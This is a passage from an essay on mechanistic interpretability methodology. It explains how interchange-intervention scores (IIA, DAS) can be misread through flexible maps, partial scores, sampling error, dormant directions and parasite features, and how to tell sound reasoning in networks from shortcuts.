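Geiger and colleagues propose judging mappings by whether they help us predict a system's behaviour in new situations. Experimenters see only a small sample of that behaviour, and most tasks have no precise boundary. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces using $\mathcal{M}$, she should also be able to judge pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. Her failure would suggest that what we identified as $B_2$ does not represent sameness in general. A mapping that does not reflect how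 a system works is unlikely to support such predictions.

Sutter's team ran a small test of this idea. The maps for random Pythia models had scored almost perfectly on sentences that were not in the maps' training data, but the names in those sentences were. When the team used entirely different names for the final test, they could no longer find a working map for the random model, so the earlier maps had apparently depended on particular names. In the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and rotations scored reasonably well.

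But new inputs do not always expose a false map, because a map that has itself learned to compare objects can also compare new ones. In the pair-matching experiment, the objects were random lists of numbers, so the test objects were new, yet the random network still scored above 80%.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables predict when a language model will be right. They used DAS to find the variables behind correct answers on ordinary inputs, then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency of a price, and tried to predict which answers would still be correct.

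Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, works on one answer at a time. In the witness example, an experimenter would copy the activations for $J$ from a new transcript into several old ones without footage that the network got right. If the resulting answers agree with the network's answer to the new transcript, that answer probably depended on $J$. If they disagree, something else probably produced it, and the method predicts a mistake.

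They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to spot mistakes from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The confidence scores come from whichever version did best.

| Task for Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
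|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price within the range? | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The same, with another currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who receives the object? | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| The same, with names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Following an instruction | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| The same, with longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best predictor on ordinary price questions but did little better than guessing after the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten tests with altered inputs, and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. It did not beat confidence on ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects, probably because the high-level model for these was very incomplete.

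This is good evidence that variables found through swaps can reflect how a model works beyond the inputs used to find them. It is only indirect evidence for preferring linear maps, because Huang and colleagues did not test non-linear ones. They also found that higher IIA generally meant better predictions on ordinary inputs, except when IIA was already close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness on altered inputs poorly, perhaps because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Two maps with equally good IIA can therefore differ in how well they predict, and Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that predicts better.

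Predicting a model's answers correctly doesn't rule out deviant reasoning, because a shortcut that works equally well in dollars and lira would make the answers just as predictable as sound reasoning would. The new inputs have to include cases where the shortcut leads to a different answer than the evidence does.

### When a shortcut fits as well

Even the strictest maps do not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched every group of neurons for the intermediate variables of two different algorithms. Both algorithms had an IIA of 100%, and each could be mapped onto the network in several ways. The researchers use a statistical term and call the explanation not *identifiable*, because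 more than one explanation meets the standards for a good one.

XOR has only four inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs on which a false hypothesis could fail. Larger tasks can make algorithms easier to tell apart, as the Alpaca results showed, but Sutter's experiments suggest that a flexible map can remove this advantage.

Méloux and colleagues question whether we need a unique explanation at all. Someone who wants to predict or control a network might be content with several. Two explanations may also be compatible if one is simply more detailed, though the team counts them as incompatible if they aim to explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail but posit different algorithms or locations. Ruling out deviance does not require a unique explanation either. If two *sound* algorithms both fit a network, it hardly matters which one it uses. What matters is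 whether a shortcut would also have allowed the sound algorithm to pass. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{shortcut})}.$$

If a network that uses a shortcut is as likely to pass as one that reasons soundly, the first fraction on the right is 1, so a pass does not change the odds, however high the score.

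The network that sets $j$ from official language passed every swap because such language always appeared with good testimony. Suppose we add transcripts with official language, an unreliable witness and camera footage. The network still answers "yes", which is correct because of the footage. But copying its $j$ into a case with no evidence also produces "yes" when the algorithm requires "no", so the swap exposes the shortcut. However, if the site also contains $W$ and $R$, which the network never uses, a flexible map could compute $J$ from them and produce activations that lead to "no". The network would then pass again, although its own answers still depend on official language.

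Experimenters can reduce this danger by starting with neurons and rotations and moving to more flexible maps only when those fail. They should report the score for each kind of map, since finding a variable with a rotation is stronger evidence than finding it with eight non-linear layers. They can also train maps on randomly initialised copies of the network, giving them the same amount of training. If those maps score 80%, a score of 85% on the trained network means little. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further safeguards: giving each variable separate parts of the system, penalising maps that assume away causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It acknowledges that these do not eliminate contrived maps, and Sutter's theorem covers maps that satisfy the first and third.

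Random networks are a useful control for maps that learn the task, but they cannot show whether a map would mistake one trained algorithm for another. To test that, an experimenter could copy Sutter's experiment with known algorithms, training one network to use the evidence and another to use official language, then testing both for the sound algorithm with the same kind of map. If only the network that uses the evidence passes, that kind of map is strict enough, at least for this shortcut.

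*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a way to compare networks without an alignment map. The method takes two networks, makes variants of each by changing components that do not affect its behaviour, and checks whether the activations of one network's variants are more like each other than like those of the other network's variants. Sun and Toneva tested it on 600 transformers that each use one of six hand-written algorithms to detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks with the same algorithm looked highly alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 within the group of four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between these and the two that count. An experimenter could use the method to check whether a network looks more like one trained on the evidence or one trained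 on a shortcut. But the similarity measure is linear, so it would not settle whether the network encodes its variables non-linearly.

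## Reading a partial score

Interchange experiments on language models rarely produce a perfect score. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. With DAS, they reached an IIA of 65% in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in the best layer of Gemma-2 2B. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a high-level model that scores 70% is mostly right or could be a completely misleading account of the network.

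We can't tell from the number alone, because quite different situations can produce it:

- The network treats every input alike, but the high-level model describes what it does slightly wrongly. All its answers might still rest on the evidence in the right way, through a process that nobody has written down correctly.
- The network follows the high-level model on some inputs and does something else on others. Some answers may then be properly based and others not, and the experimenter has to find out which.
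- The site stores only part of the variable. She has then learned something about where the network keeps the evidence, but little about whether it reasons well.
- She has tested too few swaps, and the true score is higher or lower. In that case she should draw no conclusion about basing yet.

### Counting the swaps that matter

Suppose the hypothesis in the witness example is that a certain site stores $J$, which records what the testimony establishes. In fact the site stores just $W$, the report, and the network combines it with the witness's reliability $R$ in a later layer. Write $b$ for the base and $s$ for the source. After a swap, the hypothesis predicts the first of these answers, but the network gives the second:

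$$(W_s \wedge R_s) \vee F_b \qquad\text{and}\qquad (W_s \wedge R_b) \vee F_b.$$

They differ only if the base has no footage, the source contains a report, and exactly one of the two witnesses is reliable. Each condition holds for half of the 64 pairs, independently of the others, so 8 swaps fail. The IIA is 56/64, or 87.5%.

| What the hypothesis predicts | Pairs | Swaps that match |
|---|---|---|
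| "No" becomes "yes" | 6 | 2 |
| "Yes" becomes "no" | 6 | 4 |
| The answer stays the same | 52 | 50 |
| All pairs | 64 | 56 |

A swap with no effect would match on 52 pairs, so this score is weaker than it looks. On the 12 pairs where the evidence is supposed to change the answer, swapping at this site gives the correct answer only half the time. The experimenter should therefore report those pairs separately.

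She shouldn't discard the other 52 pairs, because they can expose a swap that changes too much. In the two failures among them, the base has a reliable witness who reports nothing, and the source has an unreliable witness who reports seeing the suspect. The testimony establishes nothing in either input, but the swap attaches the source's report to the base's reliable witness, and the network outputs "yes".

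*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that uses facts about things such as cities, sets a precedent for keeping the two counts apart. It gives one score for whether a swap changes the attribute it targets and another for whether it leaves the other attributes alone, then averages the two. For the site that stores $W$, an equal average of the two rates would be about 73%, compared with 50% for a swap that does nothing. That is more informative than 87.5%, but I see no reason to average the rates when both can be reported.

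Both counts depend on which pairs she draws. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling can leave out the pairs that matter most, and they choose pairs on which rival hypotheses predict different outputs. In one of their examples, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. If the swap has no effect, the answer stays at 42. If it copies only the carry, which is 0 in the source, the answer becomes 32. If it copies the whole answer, the result is 77.

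The score also depends on the mix of inputs, even when the network and the site stay the same. The site that stores $W$ scores 87.5% when half the cases include footage. It would score 97.5% if nine cases in ten included footage, and 75% if none did.

### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

In all eight failures, the two witnesses differ in reliability. If we sort the inputs by whether the witness is reliable, every swap within each group succeeds. This suggests that the site lacks information about the witness's reliability.

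Li and colleagues turn this into a general method. They connect two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted output in both directions, then search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which helps show that the groups are not an accident of the sample. Because a connection requires success in both directions, the share of connected pairs is usually lower than the IIA. If 24% of pairs are connected, the IIA could be anywhere from 24% to 62%.

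They first tried this on the logic task described earlier, in which GPT-2-small computes $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$. They deliberately started with a poor hypothesis, that a site in layer 7 stores the final answer, and got an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, one where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was false, so the final answer was $o_3$, and one where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was true. This suggests that the site stores only $o_3$. If each $o$ is true half the time, such a site should score about 81%, which is close to the observed score. The network was solving the task by a sound method, and the missing 22% came from the hypothesis mislabeling what the site stores.

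In the second task, Gemma-2-2B had to retrieve an item from a list. Its input was ten statements about who filled which container with which liquid, followed by a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the network computes the relevant statement's position and retrieves the answer from there. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The hypothesis worked well when the relevant statement was among the first three or came last, but poorly for the six in between. A classifier that used only the position picked out a group with an IIA of 90%. One that used the network's own features, extracted with a sparse autoencoder, picked out one with an IIA of 98%. Yet the network had answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, so it must have had some other way of finding items in the middle.

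The third task provides much weaker evidence, although it looks like a similar success. Li's team used a version of DAS to find where Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city, while leaving facts such as the city's continent alone. The IIA on new pairs was 14.3%. Sorting the inputs produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But if both cities are English-speaking, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will stay "English", so a swap that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions they found separate a few large languages and do not represent language in general. Even that conclusion may be too strong, since the high scores within each group don't show that the directions affect the answer.

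The witness example has the same problem. All 16 swaps among the inputs with unreliable witnesses succeed, but $J$ is 0 for all of these inputs, so none of the swaps should change the answer. Only the group with reliable witnesses is a real test, and there the answer should change on 4 of 16 pairs. A group counts as evidence that the network uses a variable only if the variable takes different values within the group and the answer changes accordingly. The list task meets this condition because the well-behaved group contains four different positions.

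### One algorithm for some inputs, another for the rest

Researchers have looked for such groups since the earliest interchange experiments. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studied a BERT model that judged whether one sentence entails another. The algorithm they compared it with determines how two words, such as "pugs" and "dogs", are related, and reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not". They ran about seven million swaps at one site, covering every pair of inputs, and searched for groups in which every swap succeeded. The four groups they report contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 inputs.

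If swaps had affected the answers at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below one hundred-millionth. The team also checked that many swaps within each group changed the answer, so these groups were not trivial. But seven million pairs implies roughly 2,600 inputs, and the largest group contains less than 4% of them, so the title's claim that the network *partially* embeds the algorithm is about right.

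Pîslar and colleagues consider this standard too rigid, because one failed swap excludes an input. They propose *combined causal models*, which assign different inputs to different algorithms. For adding three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, a combined model might add $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is small, and $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is larger. Some inputs may go to a *trivial model*, which passes every swap because it specifies only that the site contains the finished sum, not how the network computed it.

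The experimenter can therefore reach any score she likes by handing the difficult inputs to the trivial model, much as she could pass causal scrubbing by claiming that everything matters. To keep this honest, Pîslar's team report the *strength* of a hypothesis, which is the share of inputs that it assigns to non-trivial models:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

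A score of 100% at a strength of 40% is a modest claim about the network, and the two figures together make that plain.

One experiment combined causal models of GPT-2-small, which had been trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had finished adding them. In the layers between, every non-trivial causal model got a partial score on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs at high IIA than single models did. The gains were clearer on a second task, evaluating short logical formulas. At an IIA of 100%, single models covered at most half of the 64 inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

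Some of this improvement is guaranteed. The search begins with the largest group of inputs that any single model can explain and then adds groups for other models, so using more models can hardly reduce the coverage. The search also returns lists of inputs without a rule for why an input belongs on one list rather than another. Li's classifiers supply such a rule, which can be tested on inputs that weren't used to form the groups.

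If the groups hold up, they matter a great deal for basing. Suppose a network evaluates the testimony properly in short transcripts but relies on official language in long ones. An average score wouldn't accurately describe its reasoning in either case, but the experimenter could use a combined model to identify which answers to worry about.

### Several processes behind one answer

Sorting inputs won't help if the network runs several processes on the same input. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) shows that this happens in the middle of lists. Suppose a list says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The network could find the answer in three ways. It could work out that the question is about the fourth statement and go there (the *positional* mechanism). It could look for the statement that contains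 "Tim" (*lexical*). Or it could follow a pointer, set up in an earlier step, to the word "tea" (*reflexive*).

All three lead to "tea", so ordinary questions cannot separate them. The researchers therefore built a source in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Copying the activations from this source into the base should produce:

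- "jam" if they carry a position, because Ann now comes second and the base's second item is jam;
- "ale" if they carry the name "Ann";
- "pie" if they carry a pointer to the source's answer;
- "tea" if they have no effect.

With 20 statements in the list, position alone decided the output near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of outputs. Many of the others were items close to the right position, which suggests that the network had only approximate information about position there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this imprecision. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

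The team tested whether the supposed pointer was just the answer itself by using a source whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the base. After the swap, the network did not output "cod", which is consistent with a pointer that has nothing to point to. The same swap one layer later did make it output "cod", so the first result was not due to a general failure to output words missing from the list.

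They then wrote a causal model that adds the three signals together. The score for the item in statement $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R],$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the statements that the three mechanisms pick out, and the $w$ terms are weights learned from data. The positional signal is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ that gets wider towards the middle of the list, while the other two each favour a single item. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, this model's predictions scored 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely.

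This is strong evidence that the network mixes the three signals, but the 0.95 describes averages. For each combination of positions, the team averaged the network's output probabilities over 150 swaps before comparing them with the model's predictions. The model can match these averages closely and still make sizeable errors on individual questions.

This mixture isn't deviant, because all three mechanisms find the answer through the relevant statement. But it shows that a partial score doesn't always mean that some answers are good and the rest are bad. If a network instead added a signal from the testimony to a signal from official language, every answer might rest partly on the evidence and partly on the shortcut.

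### How precise the score is

A partial score may also be partly luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an estimate of an average over all the inputs and swaps that the experimenter's claim is about, which she has to specify beforehand. If she tests $n$ randomly chosen swaps, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true score lies within

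$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. With 100 swaps, that is nearly 14 percentage points either way, so a measured 90% might really be 77%. Getting within 5 points takes 738 swaps.

This guarantee assumes that she fixed $n$ in advance. If she checks the score as she goes and stops when it looks good, she will tend to stop on a lucky streak. Asiaee recommends intervals that remain valid however often she looks. One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler who bets, before each swap, against the claim that the true score is some value $m$. After $n$ swaps, his capital has grown by a factor of

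$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big),$$

where $B_t$ is 1 if swap $t$ matches and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of his bet. If $m$ is the true score, he has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying his money by 20. The experimenter can therefore rule out any $m$ against which he has done so.

Asiaee tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits and on simplified versions of it that keep only some of the 512 units in one layer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with 256 units agreed with the original on about 99% of swaps. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify that its true score was at least 90%, while intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,141. But when each unit had a 50% chance, the same version scored 69%, and no simplified version could be certified at 90%. The 10% test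 was probably easier because small changes often leave the predicted digit the same.

Searching for the best site adds another source of error. If an experimenter tries 100 sites and reports the highest score, that score is probably partly due to chance. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed 5% chance of error by 100, which widens an interval of 5 points either way to 7.5. Another option is to test the chosen site on new pairs.

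Estimating a badly chosen score precisely does not make it meaningful. Asiaee says explicitly that the method estimates a quantity precisely but does not show that the quantity captures the causal structure of interest. The witness example has no sampling error, because it includes all 64 possible pairs, but its score of 87.5% is still misleading.

### Nine answers in ten

It is tempting to read an IIA of 90% as meaning that the network bases nine answers in ten on the evidence. But IIA counts swaps, and every swap involves two inputs. Suppose the network follows the algorithm on a share $q$ of inputs, and swaps succeed reliably only when both inputs are among these. If the remaining swaps match by luck at a rate $c$, then

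$$\mathrm{IIA} = q^2 + (1 - q^2)\,c.$$

If there are no lucky matches, an IIA of 90% means that $q$ is about 95%. If $c$ is 81%, which is the rate in the witness example when a swap has no effect, $q$ is only about 68%.

Even this assumes that the failures come from particular inputs that the network handles differently, which is not true for the site that stores $W$. The failures there are spread evenly over the four base inputs without footage, each of which fails with two of the eight sources. The network answers all eight inputs by the same sound rule, and the score is below 100% only because the experimenter mislabelled the site.

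A network can also score higher while reasoning worse. The network that computes $J$ correctly but answers from the footage alone gets one input wrong, a reliable report with no footage. If the experimenter excludes that input, seven inputs and 49 pairs remain. The swap on $J$ matches the hypothesis on 46 of them, for an IIA of 94%. On the other three, the hypothesis predicts a changed answer, but the network's answer stays the same. This network never uses the testimony, yet it scores higher than the one that always uses it properly, which gets 87.5%. Excluding wrong answers is normally sensible, but here it removes the only input on which ignoring the testimony produces a wrong answer.

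To support a claim about nine answers in ten, an experimenter would have to count inputs instead of swaps. She could sort the inputs as Li and colleagues do, check that the evidence variable changes the answer within the good group, and then count how many new inputs fall into that group. The result would still depend on the variable being what she thinks it is, and passing the swaps doesn't establish that, since the network that set $j$ from official language passed all 64.

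Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation gives each new input its own score, so it gets closer to assessing individual answers. It tests whether the site holds the right value on that input by copying the value into old runs, which do the rest of the computation. To find out whether the new answer depends on that value, the experimenter also has to swap in the other direction, using the new input as the base.

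## Detecting passes produced by the intervention itself

An interchange intervention is supposed to change the answer through connections the network normally uses, but the swap can also create a new connection. In Sosa's example, a demon makes a fragile vase shatter by zapping it at the moment of impact, and an experimenter can do something similar without meaning to. If her swap measures the evidence in one part of the activations and pushes on another part that controls the answer, the answer changes just as it would if the network had used the evidence. Her high score is then a *false pass*, because it comes from a deviant causal chain that the swap created and not from how the network normally computes.

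### Waking a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when DAS learns a single direction. Call a direction *disconnected* if the base and source activations differ along it but nothing later in the network depends on it. Call a direction *dormant* if moving the activations along it would change the output, but the base and source have the same value there. Swapping along either direction alone does nothing. Now let $u$ be a disconnected direction and $m$ a dormant one, perpendicular to each other and of length one, and swap along the direction $v = (u + m)/\sqrt{2}$ halfway between them:

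$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = h_b + \big(v^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)\,v = h_b + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)(u + m).$$

The inputs differ only along $u$, but the swap also moves the activations along $m$, and this changes the output.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third alone normally determines the output. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping the third value makes the output 5, as it should. But swapping along the sum of the first two directions turns the hidden values into $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

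Makelov's team found a more realistic case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the earlier one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. Previous research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the giver's name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing. The team used DAS to look for the position of the giver's name both in this MLP's hidden neurons and in the residual stream. The source sentences had the two names in the opposite order, so a successful swap should make GPT-2 wrongly output the giver's name.

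The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, measured in logits (the scores that a network turns into probabilities). A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What the researchers copied | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden neurons | −8% | 0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
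| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying everything in the MLP slightly increased the right name's lead, but copying only one direction inside it removed almost half of that lead. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. Removing the learned direction's disconnected part eliminated most of the direction's effect, as we would expect if the rest was nearly dormant. The direction in the residual stream lost much less of its effect, and the team regards it as a faithful representation of the name's position.

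### What the reply disputes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the copying network, the third hidden value carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of its direction shrinks the vector from $(0, 0, 1)$ to $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap using this shorter vector has only 20% of the original effect.

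That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one restores the full effect in this network, making the output 5 again, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make matters worse. But rescaling also restores the full effect for the supposedly illusory direction. Because the network has only one output, removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same line. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions here, which supports the reply's conclusion, though for a different reason. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

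More broadly, they argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a real representation will often lie partly along disconnected directions. They consider this a fact about geometry and agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common.

Wu and colleagues also interpret the experiment as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. A swap that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves its lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already defended measuring the lead on the grounds that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect of this size could flip the answer together. Both points are fair, but an experimenter who relied on IIA would have rejected the MLP direction anyway. A second experiment, on factual recall, is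 weaker. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only make the network return the source's answer.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe an effect that a network can produce but normally does not. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could be described as containing two representations of the name's position that usually cancel out and that the swap separates. But they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. The disagreement may not matter to someone who only wants to control the network. But a pathway that is active only during a swap cannot be how the evidence caused the network's ordinary answer, so the effect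 is misleading about basing under either description.

### Joining two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* describes false passes that can score well on IIA and do not require a dormant direction. A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by some feature, and a *steering direction* controls some aspect of the output. If an alignment map joins a discriminative direction to a steering direction that is unrelated to it in the network, the result is a parasite feature.

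The paper begins with a thought experiment about a language model that matches verbs to their subjects, so that "the key" leads to "is" and "the keys" to "are". The model is given an extra neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before on every input. However, a map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Copying the combined feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man makes the model continue with "are", so by the usual standard, the model implements an algorithm in which women take plural verbs.

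The same thing can happen in the witness task. One network described earlier computes $j$ from the testimony but answers from the footage $f$ alone, and the experimenter's straightforward swap on $j$ failed on 3 of the 49 pairs of inputs that it gets right. Suppose this network answers "yes" whenever $f$ exceeds 0.3. If she allows any invertible linear map, she can describe the layer with the coordinates $j$ and $f - 0.5j$, copy the first from the source and keep the second from the base. This changes the footage value to

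$$f_b + 0.5\,(j_s - j_b).$$

Good testimony in the source now adds 0.5 to $f$, which is enough for a "yes" when the base has no footage. Removing good testimony from a base with footage leaves $f$ at 0.5, so the answer is still "yes". All 49 swaps succeed, although the network never uses the testimony. Requiring rotations would not prevent this, because a swap along a single direction tilted 25 degrees from $j$ towards $f$ also succeeds in all 49 cases.

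*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can pass every swap under these conditions:

- Some direction steers the output, so that moving the activations far enough either way along it determines which of two outputs appears.
- A different direction separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't, with a gap between the two groups.
- The gap is wide compared with the spread within each group, and ordinary activations don't lie too close to the point where the steering direction changes the output.

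None of these conditions requires the feature to have any effect on the output. The map in the proof produces swaps of the form

$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = h_b + \big(r^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)\,w,$$

where $r$ is the discriminative direction and $w$ includes as much of the steering direction as is needed. With a rotation, $r$ and $w$ have to be the same, so the map cannot amplify a small difference. The paper's version of the theorem for rotations therefore requires the two groups to be much further apart.

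### Gendered verbs and a carry that adds seven

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations, applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of them. The researchers trained such maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make the gender of the subject control the number of the verb in the language model Pythia-1b. On 50 new pairs, these maps had a strong effect, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent one. In GPT-2 Medium, however, rotations did just as well as the looser maps, and both raised the odds of the target verb form about twelvefold at their best layers. Restricting the map to rotations is therefore sensible, but it doesn't rule out passes produced by the intervention itself.

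This parasite feature is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender. The second task is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. It concerns the variable for carrying a one that the *MIB* benchmark looked for in Llama-3.1-8B. Changing this variable should change the total by ten. Rotations had reached an IIA of only 65%, but the looser map seemed to find the variable.

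The researchers then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the total by an amount other than ten. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds seven, so the success with a carry that adds ten is very weak evidence about how Llama adds.

They examined the result with two diagnostics. The first, an *intervention landscape*, plots the model's output over the two coordinates on which the linear part of the alignment map acts. The researchers picked points all over this plane, moved the activations of a randomly chosen input to each point, and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. In the gender and carry tasks, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the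 other. All the original inputs lay in a strip where the output did not change, so the difference between the two groups of inputs had no natural connection with the difference between the outputs.

The second diagnostic was to delete both coordinates from Llama's activations at that layer. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13 points, so the deleted coordinates may have mattered slightly more than random ones, but Llama could clearly add without them. The paper describes this as strong evidence rather than proof, because networks can compensate for deleted parts (self-repair). The result also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, because one could be represented non-linearly.

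The definition is also somewhat vague, because it requires the two directions to be "causally independent" and the paper has no exact test for this. It relies on signs such as perpendicular directions or grammatically distinct features. Two perpendicular directions could still interact in a later layer, so a landscape with crossed diagonals is a reason for suspicion but needs support from other evidence. The map that makes a carry add seven provides that evidence for addition.

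### When part of a state does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from published results in which swapping a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state at the same site. This is puzzling because the whole state includes everything that the direction contains. The extra effect therefore needs an explanation other than DAS having isolated the right variable, even though a larger effect can look like stronger evidence that it has.

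Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, which says how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. To a first approximation, whole-state patching changes the output by $w^\top\Delta$. If we divide the space into perpendicular directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$, this becomes

$$w^\top\Delta = \sum_i (w^\top d_i)(d_i^\top\Delta),$$

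and each term is the effect of swapping along one direction. One term can exceed the total only if the others add up to a negative number. A learned direction therefore beats the whole state by leaving out changes that would have pulled the output back.

In the paper's two-dimensional example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Whole-state patching has an effect of 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two inputs do not differ. Swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects sum to 1. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, whole-state patching has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This second case is the disconnected and dormant pair described earlier.

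More generally, if $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$, the best single direction has an effect of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\Big)$$

times that of the whole state. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last activation before the output. A direction chosen purely for its effect could then do about 3.3 times as much as the whole state.

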